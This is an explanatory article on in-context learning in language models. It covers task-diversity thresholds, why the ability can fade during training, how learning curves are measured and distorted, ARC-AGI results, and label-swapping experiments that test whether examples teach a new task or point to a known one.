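$$\hat{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)} \cdot x_j\big)^2\Big),$$

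where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, so tasks that fit the examples better count for more. The second is ridge regression, which is the best possible if any task from the normal distribution may come up:

$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y.$$

Here the rows of $X$ are the example inputs, $y$ lists their answers and $I$ is the identity matrix.

For example, suppose the training tasks are $w = 1$ and $w = 3$, the noise variance is 1, and the new task is $w = 5$. After nine examples with input 1 and answer 5, the first predictor estimates 3, and more examples cannot raise that estimate. Ridge regression estimates 45/10 = 4.5 and gets closer to 5 with every further example.

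With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the first predictor and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, they became more like ridge regression. Below a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (roughly 16,000 to 33,000), further training on the same tasks made the model more like the first predictor. Above the threshold, it made the model more like ridge regression, even though the first predictor would have had a lower training loss. For a smaller transformer, the threshold was between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks.

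This is a problem for the simplest Bayesian account, in which the model's starting probabilities match its training data. A new task would start with a probability of zero, and no number of examples could raise it. The number of tasks needed also roughly doubled each time Raventós and colleagues doubled the length of $w$, while the space of possible tasks grew exponentially. So a model may not need to see close to a full sample of the tasks it will later face.

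### Why the ability can fade

Chan and colleagues trained their models for 500,000 steps. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports the same kind of experiment run for up to 50 million steps, using only bursty sequences. The ability to learn from context emerged, peaked and then disappeared, while memorising slowly improved. The training loss fell throughout, so a developer watching only the loss would have missed the change.

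Deeper models showed no consistent advantage. More characters and wider models made the decline more gradual, and a moderate skew in frequencies delayed it. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, seemed to prevent the decline over the period tested, but the models trained with it memorised little or nothing.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the effect in a two-layer transformer and found that its final strategy combined memorized labels with information from the context. Suppose character X had the label 24 in training and Y had 25. The researchers swapped the labels in the context and tested the model on X. Early in training the model output 25, the label in the context. Later it output 24, the label it had memorized. But this still depended on 24 appearing somewhere in the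 context, and without it the model did barely better than chance.

The two strategies compete, but both use the same second-layer attention heads, which change little during the switch. In the first layer, heads that had attended to the previous token, as the induction mechanism requires, begin attending to the current token instead. The shared second layer helps explain why learning from context appears at all. A model trained on data that required learning from context made very slow progress, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second-layer weights from a model that had ended up with the hybrid strategy.

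Singh and colleagues also found that learning from context persisted if the context contained exactly the same drawing as the query, rather than another drawing of the same character. A 12-layer model showed no sign of decline either. Text often repeats names and words exactly, which may be one reason language models keep the ability, though this experiment doesn't test that.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, put the effects of task diversity and training time into one formula. They treat a model as a blend of a memorising predictor, which knows only the training tasks, and a generalising one, which covers all tasks of that kind. After $N$ training steps on $D$ tasks, the log odds in favour of memorising are

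$$\eta(N, D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}.$$

$\Delta L$ is the memorising predictor's advantage in training loss, and the last term is a penalty for its greater complexity, since it must store every task. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the skew above.) Early in training the penalty is larger, so the model generalises. The first term grows with training and may eventually outweigh the penalty, in which case the model memorises. With $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ fitted to some of the training runs, the formula predicted transformers' outputs very well, with an average $R^2$ of 0.97 for linear regression.

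Setting $\eta = 0$ gives the time at which memorising takes over:

$$N^{*} = \left[\frac{\Delta K(D)^{\beta}}{\gamma\,\Delta L(D)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the ratio in brackets would quadruple the time. With enough tasks, the two predictors give nearly the same answers, so $\Delta L$ approaches zero and the model may never switch.

Wurgaft and colleagues found that, in an experiment on drawing balls from urns, their models drifted slowly towards memorising even when there were many tasks, which suggests that the threshold depends on how long training lasts. But Raventós and colleagues had found that the threshold did not move when they trained their small transformer four times as long. The two groups used different tasks and training schedules, so neither result settles whether the threshold depends on training length.

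*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a simpler explanation of why generalising comes first. The general solution is close to a simplified version of the memorising one, much as the first few terms of a series approximate the whole. A model on its way to memorising therefore passes near the general solution, which fades when the model stops underfitting.

### Has fading appeared in full-size language models?

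So far, published checkpoints show the ability to learn from context fading during pretraining only in a narrow form. The closest evidence comes from *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024), which studied saved checkpoints of MultiBERTs, language models trained to fill in missing words. The study replaced the noun and adjective in sentences such as "The dog is happy" with random vectors, then tested whether each could still be identified as a noun or an adjective from the model's hidden states. Accuracy rose early in training and fell to chance by the end. The same pattern appeared in Pythia-1.4B, which predicts the next token. With ordinary words, reliance on context declined much more slowly.

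This loss affects tokens the model has never trained on, but most new words in a prompt consist of familiar tokens. For example, GPT-3 could use the invented word "yalubalu" after reading its definition.

On broader tests, the ability tends to level off during pretraining. *ICLEval* (2024) followed checkpoints of three open models, including Baichuan2-7B. Learning from context improved little after about 220 billion training tokens, while the models' stored knowledge kept growing. The ability to pick up a format fluctuated, but there was no general decline.

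Some harder skills appear very late in pretraining. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models invented word endings for "big", "small", "one" and "many", showed three of the four combinations and asked for the fourth. If "big" is "-or", "one" is "-um" and "many" is "-nak", then "big many wug" should be "wug-or-nak". A model that copies the ending of the nearest example gives "wug-or-um". In OLMo-2-7B, an open model, it took between 336 and 630 billion training tokens for the requested meaning to influence the answer more than the nearest example did. Accuracy passed chance at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model could write the form without a list of choices only at about 3.6 trillion.

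Progress wasn't always steady or successful. Of the 16 series of checkpoints that Yang and colleagues examined, only four ended above the study's accuracy criterion. In one of the four, SmolLM3-3B, the nearest example later regained some of its influence. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) found that OLMo-2-7B learned to copy a repeated label first and to find a label by category much later. The second skill had appeared by 630 billion tokens and was only slightly weaker at 3.9 trillion. The one-billion-weight version never acquired it.

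### Learning from examples in DNA

Chan and colleagues' results raise the question of whether human language is special. Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, tested this with Evo2, a family of models trained mainly to predict the next nucleotide (A, C, G or T) in DNA. They compared Evo2 with Qwen3, a family of language models, using versions without instruction training. The largest models they tested, Evo2 with 40 billion weights and Qwen3 with 14 billion, took similar amounts of computation to train.

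The tasks had to make sense in both alphabets, so the researchers wrote 100 rules that turn one string of eight bits into another, for example by reversing it or flipping every bit. They replaced 0 and 1 with two random nucleotides for Evo2 and two random digits for Qwen3. If A stands for 0 and C for 1, flipping every bit turns ACACCCAA into CACAAACC. Each prompt contained between 1 and 128 examples of a rule, followed by a new string.

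In both families, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples. With 128 examples, the two larger Evo2 models got more than 40% right and the largest Qwen3 model nearly 35%. All three beat a baseline that always gave the most common answer in the prompt, and the baseline didn't improve with more examples. The models must therefore have used the new string as well as the overall pattern of answers.

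These results don't show that Evo2 is the better learner. In this format, Qwen3 copied a string correctly only 12.5% of the time, but it can easily learn to copy when arrows and line breaks separate the examples. Long runs of a few symbols are also much more like Evo2's training data than Qwen3's. Breslow and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof.

Evo2, a model trained on DNA, can learn from examples in its context, which rules out the view that only human language can produce this ability. The result is still compatible with the broader claim that the ability depends on properties of the training data. DNA also has repeats and recurring motifs, and Chan and colleagues had already pointed out that burstiness and skewed frequencies occur in many kinds of natural data. Breslow and colleagues accept that properties shared by language and DNA may be responsible. Evo2 also mixes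 attention with convolutional layers, which combine nearby tokens in a fixed pattern, so a pure transformer isn't necessary.

### What carries over to frontier models

The mechanism probably carries over to real language models better than the numbers do. Yang and colleagues tested something like it by continuing the pretraining of SmolLM2-1.7B. Passages that only defined a term and later used it made no difference on their word-ending task. When 3% of the training text defined endings and then required the model to work out words from them, the model went from copying to applying the definitions. Models seem to learn this skill from text they can't predict well without using the context in that way.

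The thresholds found in linear regression can't be applied to frontier models. In linear regression, a task is a list of numbers, and researchers can count how many the model has seen. As Raventós and colleagues acknowledge, there is no agreed way to count the tasks in a web-scale collection of text, so we don't know how far above or below a threshold a frontier model is.

The experiments also don't predict whether longer training would make a frontier model lose the ability. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks switched to memorising more readily and that more varied data delayed the switch. Frontier models have both more weights and more varied data than the networks in these experiments. The open checkpoints suggest that the effect of variety has mostly been stronger so far. Still, a falling loss doesn't guarantee that a model will keep the ability, so developers have good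 reason to test context learning separately during training. Developers now also train models deliberately to use context, so a frontier model's skill at it no longer comes only from pretraining and is weak evidence for any of these explanations.

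## How is learning from examples measured?

The basic tool is a learning curve, which plots a model's accuracy on a task against the number of worked examples in its prompt. To draw one, researchers put $n$ examples into the prompt, ask new questions with known answers and record the share that the model gets right. They repeat this for several values of $n$, ideally with several random choices of examples each time. If $A(n)$ is the accuracy with $n$ examples, the gain from the examples is

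$$A(n) - A(0).$$

The final score combines what the model learned from the prompt with what it could do already, so the gain is usually more informative about learning. Suppose two models sort customer emails into categories, with these invented results:

| Examples in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model A | 80% | 82% | 83% | 84% |
| Model B | 30% | 52% | 66% | 75% |

Model A has the higher final score, but the examples raised its accuracy by only 4 points, compared with 45 for Model B. Part of the difference arises because A had less room to improve. To allow for that, we can divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

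$$\frac{A(n) - A(0)}{1 - A(0)}.$$

By this measure, A closed 20% (4/20) of the gap to a perfect score, and B closed 64% (45/70). B still learned more from the examples, but A is the better choice for someone who only needs emails sorted.

The gain can also overstate learning. B may have understood the categories already but written "This looks like a complaint" where the scoring program accepted only "complaint". A single example would fix that, and B did gain 22 of its 45 points from the first one. Starting the comparison at one example removes much of this effect, and B then gains 23 points while A gains 2.

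### What can distort the curve

The order of the examples can greatly affect accuracy. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested all 24 orders of four labelled review snippets on models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy at telling positive snippets from negative ones, while others gave about 50%, no better than guessing. With most of the bad orders, the model gave one label far too often.

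A good order for one model did not predict a good order for another. One order scored 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-weight version of GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next smaller version. Adding examples raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce the spread between orders. For the largest GPT-3 model, the standard deviation was only 0.6 points on the reviews but 7.3 points on Subj, a task that involves telling subjective sentences from objective ones.

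Newer models' accuracy still varies with the choice and order of examples, though less than older models' did. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open models with up to 27 billion weights, along with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. Each task used ten sets of examples, with each set in ten orders. Reordering the same examples produced an average standard deviation of 2.0 points in accuracy, compared with 2.3 for replacing them. For GPT-5-nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples. So if two models differ by a point or two on a single prompt, another order could easily reverse their ranking.

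Averaging over several orders makes comparisons fairer. Searching for the best order is more problematic because it uses extra labelled data. Li, Wang and colleagues found that about 250 extra labelled questions were enough to pick an order close to the best one. A researcher who does this has used more than 250 labelled examples, even if the curve plots the result as using only eight.

Scores also depend on the rest of the prompt. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that larger models are less sensitive to changes in the prompt, and that sensitivity drops substantially between zero examples and one. This makes $A(0)$ the least reliable point on the curve, and the gain depends on it. A badly worded instruction lowers $A(0)$ and makes the examples look more useful than they are.

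If test questions leaked into the training data, the model may recall their answers. This usually raises $A(0)$ and leaves less room for a gain. It could instead increase the gain, if examples in a benchmark's distinctive format help the model recognise the benchmark and recall more of it. Either way, the curve no longer measures what the model learned from the examples.

Even when the questions are entirely new, the model may have already learned the task in training. Most models can classify a review as positive or negative without any examples, so the examples may only show which labels to use. Researchers can test how far a model follows the examples rather than its prior knowledge by swapping the labels, so that "positive" means negative. They can also invent tasks that no model could have seen in training.

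### Copying and rule learning

A model can also answer correctly by finding the answer in its prompt. *ICLEval* therefore tests exact copying and rule learning separately. If a prompt pairs "K7" with "9F2" and later asks for the partner of "K7", the model only has to find the earlier pair and copy "9F2". If the prompt instead shows "abc" becoming "cba" and "4821" becoming "1284", then asks about "mnop", the answer "ponm" isn't in the prompt, so the model has to work out that the rule is to reverse the string.

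A single average over both kinds of question could hide that a model copies perfectly but infers nothing. Copying also levels off early in pretraining, so a test made up mostly of copying would soon stop distinguishing between models. *ICLEval* found both abilities across a range of models and showed that size alone did not determine how well a model did.

### Functions drawn at random

Numerical tasks allow a stricter test, because researchers can work out roughly how well any learner could do. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) uses functions drawn from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. A Gaussian process's kernel, $k(x, x')$, sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together. Some kernels produce smooth curves and others jagged ones.

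If the kernel is known, there is a formula for the best prediction at a new input $x_*$:

$$\hat{f}(x_*) = k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y.$$

Here $y$ lists the answers in the examples, $K$ holds the kernel's value for every pair of example inputs, $k_*$ holds its values between the new input and each example, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The prediction is a weighted sum of the answers, and examples more closely related to the new input generally get more weight.

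Akata and colleagues gave Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights between 0 and 49 examples of each function and measured the average size of their errors. They compared the models with Gaussian-process regression, which uses the formula above and should be close to the best possible, and with a nearest-neighbour rule, which repeats the answer of the example whose input is closest to the new one.

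The models' errors generally approached those of the regression as the number of examples grew, and were well below those of the nearest-neighbour rule. The 14-billion-weight model did noticeably better than the 8-billion one, but the 32-billion one was not significantly better than the 14-billion one. When functions varied over short distances, the models beat the regression after a few examples. No predictor can beat the best possible one on average, so either the regression was not quite optimal there or the difference was due to chance.

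Beating the nearest-neighbour rule is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model could do so by ignoring the inputs and giving roughly the average answer. The functions and the noise each had a variance of 0.001, so a model that always answered zero, the average value of the functions, would make errors with a variance of 0.002. The nearest-neighbour rule can't do better than that, because the answer it copies has its own noise, and it does worse when the nearest example is far away. Coming close to the regression on smooth functions of one variable is better evidence, since there the examples allow a much better prediction than the average.

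The same experiment suggests what models assume about functions before they see much data. Akata and colleagues calculated how probable the models' predictions would be under different kernels. For functions of one variable, the predictions fitted a rough kernel best, even when the true function was smooth, whereas people tend to expect smooth functions. For functions of three or four variables, the models' predictions fitted a smooth kernel best.

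The apparent preference for roughness is partly an artefact, because a rough kernel spreads its probability over a wider range of answers and so penalises errors less. When the researchers ran the same analysis on predictions from a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel, the rough kernel again seemed to fit better. After they corrected for this, smoother kernels sometimes fitted the models' predictions better, but the models still seemed biased towards functions that vary over short distances, which makes this bias the more reliable finding. Training can also change these biases. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on smooth functions both brought the 8-billion-weight model's errors on new functions closer to those of the regression.

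### Hundreds of examples

As context windows grew, researchers began to ask whether performance would keep improving with more examples. In 2024, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* that Gemini 1.5 Pro often did better with hundreds or thousands of examples than with a few.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Long-context LLMs Struggle with Long In-context Learning*, found more mixed results with LongICLBench, a benchmark of six classification tasks with between 28 and 174 classes. The prompt contains one to five examples of each class. A model has to learn the whole set of labels from examples spread across up to 50,000 tokens, so finding one relevant passage isn't enough.

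In one of the easier tasks, models sort requests to a bank into 77 types. In the hardest, called Discovery, they choose which of 174 words or phrases best links two sentences. The table shows the accuracy of three models with one and with five examples per class.

| Model | Bank requests, one example | Bank requests, five examples | Discovery, one example | Discovery, five examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
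| GPT-4 Turbo | 73.5% | 84.4% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28.8% | 70.4% | 14.0% | 2.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60.0% | 26.0% | 1.2% | 0.2% |

Guessing would score about 0.6% on Discovery, so GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus had learned almost nothing useful. Gemini 1.5 Pro learned something from one example per class, but lost most of that gain as the prompt grew. An ideal learner should only improve with more examples, so the decline suggests that these models had trouble using long prompts. A specially trained model scored 87.4% on Discovery, but this is not a fair comparison because the dataset has at least 10,000 training examples per class.

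The order of the examples mattered here as well. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested this on another task, identifying relations between people, places and organisations. When they grouped the examples by class instead of scattering them, performance fell by 20.3% for GPT-4 Turbo and 22.3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A learning curve based only on grouped examples would have made both models look much worse.

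These models are all several generations old, so their failures don't show how current models would do on the same tasks. More recent evidence about long contexts comes from ARC-AGI-3, where a model has to learn from a growing record of its own actions and their results.

### ARC-AGI

François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests measure how well a person or an AI system can work out an unfamiliar rule from very little evidence. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A simple rule might be to colour the largest shape red.

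Without the pairs, the solver could not know what to do with the new grid, so $A(0)$ should be close to zero and almost all of the final score is gain. Because the test tasks are hidden, a system cannot memorise the answers, but it can still practise on similar public puzzles and learn what kinds of rule to expect.

Progress has been fast on all three versions:

| Version | What the solver sees | Earlier result | Later result |
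|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | A few pairs of grids | 55.5% (2024) | 87.5% (November 2025) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | A few pairs of grids, with harder rules | 24.03% (2025) | 91.25% (December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | An interactive game without instructions | Below 1% (March 2026) | 81.2% or 100%, depending on the set-up (December 2026) |

The early ARC-AGI-1 figure is the best score in that year's competition, according to ARC Prize (2024), which runs the tests. The later one is the score of a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). Both ARC-AGI-2 figures are winning competition scores on hidden tasks. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that four teams passed 85% this year and calls the test effectively saturated. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) identifies the winner as Yi-Chia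 Chen.

These competition scores measure learning from a few examples, but not always context learning, because entrants may change a model's weights during the test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the third-place entry in 2025 as a heavily engineered system that used fine-tuning at test time. A system also doesn't need to be a large language model to do fairly well. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on this year's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. To measure context learning with these puzzles, researchers have to keep the weights fixed and put the example grids in the prompt.

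ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games with no stated rules or goal, so a system has to gather its own evidence by trying things out. People with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. When Chollet (2026) introduced the test in March, the best AI systems scored below 1%.

By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that runs the model and controls what goes into its context. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other harness, called a provider adapter, keeps the model's earlier reasoning available between moves and condenses long conversations to fit in its context.

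The gap persists in newer models. In the December results that Faisal reports, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with an adapter, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon went from 49.8% to 97.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2%. OpenAI had noticed the problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that model solves all six levels of a game, although no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

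A low score with the standard harness therefore doesn't show that a model can't learn the rules of a game, because the model may have worked them out and then lost part of its reasoning between moves. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models under the same conditions and for testing how well they choose what to write down. But the adapter scores are better evidence of what current models can learn when they keep their earlier work.

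ARC-AGI-3 can also be used to compare how much evidence models and people need. Each action gives the player new information, so the number of actions is similar to the number of examples on a learning curve. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Fewer actions can reflect better planning as well as faster learning, so the count doesn't measure context learning alone.

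## Do examples teach a new task or point to a known one?

A rising learning curve shows that examples help a model, but not how. If a model gets better at labelling film reviews, the examples may have taught it which kinds of review get which label, or they may only have shown it which known task to do.

Researchers who think that examples point to a known task sometimes call this "task location". In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) conclude that, in their mathematical framework, context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. In the Bayesian version of this idea, a model infers which of its pretraining tasks it faces. Other researchers think that models can also learn a new link between inputs and answers.

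Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, make the distinction precise. A model only recognises a task if its prediction doesn't depend on which answer goes with which input:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p_\theta(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}).$$

On the right-hand side, the model is given the reviews and labels that appeared, but not how they were paired. If the pairing affects the prediction, the model is at least partly learning the task from the examples. Researchers can test for this by breaking the pairing between reviews and labels.

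### Random labels

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) compared how models performed with 16 correctly labeled examples, with 16 examples whose labels were drawn at random, and with no examples. It used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets and six models with between 774 million and 175 billion weights. It tested each model with two methods and counted each combination as a separate model, for a total of 12. The direct method chooses the label that is most probable given the input, while the channel method chooses the label that makes the input most probable.

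Giving the examples random labels usually lowered scores by no more than 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Models scored higher even with examples whose labels were all wrong than with no examples. With all labels wrong, GPT-J kept 97% of its gain from examples on multiple-choice questions, although its performance in classification fell by nearly 10%.

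Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the inputs with random sentences from unrelated text lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points with the direct method. The examples seem to have helped mainly by showing the model what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to format them.

Some effects were much larger than these averages, such as a loss of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on a dataset of financial news. Several models also did no better than guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could hardly lower their scores.

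A more basic problem is that random labels show what a model relies on, but not what it could learn. Suppose a learner assumes that the labels have either their usual meaning or the opposite one, and that one label in ten is a mistake. Each label that fits the usual meaning multiplies the odds in its favour by nine (0.9/0.1), and each label that doesn't fit divides them by nine. If eight of 16 random labels fit and eight don't, they cancel out and the learner keeps using the usual meaning, so this test can't distinguish it from a model that ignores the pairs. But four swapped labels in a row would make the learner switch to the opposite meaning, even if it started out 1,000 to 1 in favour of the usual one.

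### Swapped and meaningless labels

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped all the labels in the prompt. They gave 16 examples per class and scored the answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the examples would score below 50%. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with swapped ones, so it followed the swapped labels 77.5% of the time. The accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model fell only to about chance, and that of smaller models hardly changed.

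OpenAI had not disclosed the size of text-davinci-002, which also differs from GPT-3 in training. Google's PaLM models are a cleaner comparison because they differ only in size. The larger PaLM models also followed the swapped labels more, with accuracy on the original labels as low as 31%. The ability doesn't require a pure transformer. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* reports that a 2025 comparison of architectures also found it in state-space models, which carry forward a fixed-size summary of the text instead of accessing every earlier token directly.

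Versions of PaLM trained to follow instructions never fell below chance with swapped labels. Yet when Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", these versions did better than the originals, by 9.6 points for the smallest model. Instruction training apparently made the models better at learning from the examples, but increased their reliance on prior knowledge even more. A model might also keep to the usual meaning because the examples look like mistakes, which is often a sensible reading of a user's prompt. So a failure to follow swapped labels doesn't prove that a model can't learn them.

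Pan and colleagues used meaningless labels to distinguish recognising a known task from learning a new one. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 datasets with correct labels, with random labels, and with numbers, letters or symbols as labels. The models associated the number 0 with "negative", so the researchers reassigned the meaningless labels to classes for each prompt.

With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as models grew and were given more examples. Even the smallest GPT-3, with 350 million weights, beat guessing by about 10 points with eight examples. With meaningless labels, small models improved little with more examples, while large ones improved steadily. At 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did about as well with meaningless labels as with correct ones. The gains were smaller on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another.

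This shows that large models use the pairs, but they may have little to learn from them. A model that recognises the task as sentiment analysis only needs to learn whether 0 means positive or negative, which is one bit of information. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call task learning could be an advanced form of recognition. Recognition and task learning may also interfere with each other. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that the two compete during pretraining, and that more competition was associated with worse learning from examples.

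### Can examples override stored knowledge?

In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) repeated the random-label test with LLaMA, Llama 2 and Falcon models. They tried every number of examples that fit in the context window, rather than a fixed number. They also measured the probability each model assigned to the correct label, which can change a lot while accuracy barely changes.

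Random labels made the predictions of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights worse on all nine datasets. On film reviews, the average log probability of the correct label fell by 0.51, so its typical probability was about 40% lower. On a paraphrase task the drop was only 0.04. Kossen and colleagues suggest that Min and colleagues saw so little effect because they looked only at final scores, stopped at 16 examples, used mostly smaller models and included tasks on which the models performed close to guessing.

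They then built a task whose answers no model could have seen, which was to decide which of two of the researchers had written a private message. All but one of their models beat chance. Nothing in the models' weights described these two people's messages, though the models may already have learned how to tell authors apart in general. This task gives better evidence of learning than one with meaningless sentiment labels, because the model has to learn what distinguishes the two classes as well as what to call them.

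With swapped labels, the models often learned to give the swapped answer more than half the time. But they remained less certain than with normal labels, and their improvement levelled off. Telling them about the swap helped at first but didn't remove the gap. The models learned arbitrary labels, such as A and B, more slowly than normal labels but faster than swapped ones. Kossen and colleagues conclude that preferences from pretraining have a lasting effect that examples can't overcome.

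That conclusion seems too strong for language models in general. These 2023 models had short context windows, so the researchers could not add more examples to see whether the plateau lasted. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes a later experiment with financial news in which a language model did come to follow swapped labels, though it needed many more examples than it did to adopt a persona.

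Kossen and colleagues also changed the labels partway through a prompt. After equal numbers of normal and swapped examples, a model's predictions tended to follow whichever labelling came last. An ideal learner that assumed the rule never changed would weigh both equally. But in a real conversation, a later example may well be a correction, so favouring it isn't always a failure to learn.

### Nine artificial tasks

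Stored knowledge can help a model a lot with tasks based on film reviews and news stories. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) tried to remove that help by using nine tasks built from strings of symbols, mazes, graphs and vending-machine transactions. The paper also includes a formal argument about what counts as learning.

The argument starts from probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Let $c$ be the true rule, $f$ the learner and $E$ a set of test inputs. The learner's error is the share of inputs it gets wrong:

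$$\text{error}(f, E) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{x \in E} \mathbf{1}[f(x) \neq c(x)].$$

In de Wynter's version, the learner has learned the rule if

$$\Pr[\text{error}(f,E) \le \epsilon] \ge 1 - \delta$$

for test sets drawn from any distribution over the same kind of input. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, for instance, it must get at least 90% of answers right on at least 95% of test sets. The definition doesn't say how the learner has to work, or that it must store anything. A fixed model with examples in its prompt can therefore count as a learner, and de Wynter concludes that context learning is mathematically a form of learning. Whether a particular model learns a particular task in this way still depends on its errors.

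De Wynter's requirement that learning hold under any change of distribution is demanding. Standard PAC learning assumes that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the examples, so a model could meet the PAC standard without meeting de Wynter's.

The experiments used GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE, with up to 100 examples per prompt and about 1.89 million predictions per model. Eight of the tasks have yes-or-no answers. In three separate tasks, the model decides whether a string has an even number of zeros (parity), contains "abcabb" (pattern matching), or has one half that mirrors the other (reversal). In two others, it decides whether a series of operations produces a given result (stack) and whether a path visits every point in a graph exactly once (Hamiltonian). Two tasks involve routes through mazes, and two involve the balance on a vending machine, which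 the model either checks or calculates.

De Wynter deliberately mislabeled 5% of the items, so a model that had learned a rule perfectly should score about 95%. The table gives the best average across models for any prompt, the best average with nonsense instructions, the best score of any single model, and the best simple classifier's score where de Wynter tested one.

| Task | Best average | Nonsense instructions | Best single model | Simple classifier |
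|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Parity | 80% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Pattern matching | 94% | 92% | 96% | 87% |
| Reversal | 61% | 51% | 77% | 72% |
| Stack | 73% | 56% | 92% | 72% |
| Vending machine, check balance | 81% | 78% | 94% | 84% |
| Maze, connect two paths | 77% | 74% | 83% | – |
| Maze, solve | 63% | 54% | 70% | – |
| Hamiltonian path | 89% | 68% | 93% | – |
| Vending machine, calculate balance | 16% | 8% | 20% | – |

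More examples generally helped. On seven of the nine tasks, the models did best on average with 50 or 100 examples, and the gap between the models narrowed as examples were added. When a prompt contained only examples, average accuracy on connecting maze paths rose from 9% with two examples to 77% with 100.

Guessing would score about 50% on that task, so the 9% mostly reflects answers in the wrong format, which de Wynter counted as errors. With examples alone, excluding these answers raised average accuracy across all tasks from 43% to 53%. But it reduced de Wynter's measure of improvement per step, averaged over prompts, only from 5.4 to 4.7. Learning the format therefore explains the very low scores better than it explains the overall rise.

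The prompts with nonsense instructions are especially useful here because the normal instructions stated the rule. A model told that strings with an even number of zeros get the label 1 doesn't have to learn parity from examples. De Wynter replaced these instructions with sentences such as "Every zumpus is a shumpus" and kept the real examples. Accuracy started low, but with more examples it came close to the best results with meaningful prompts on parity, pattern matching, connecting maze paths and checking balances. This is expected in theory, because the instruction is a single piece of evidence and each example adds another.

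The convergence was far from complete on other tasks. On Hamiltonian paths, the best average was 21 points lower with nonsense instructions. De Wynter counts this as a match because it is within one standard deviation, but the standard deviation was 20 points, so the test could hardly have detected a difference. When de Wynter also scrambled the worked reasoning in the examples, average accuracy fell to 23%, largely because the models stopped answering in the right format.

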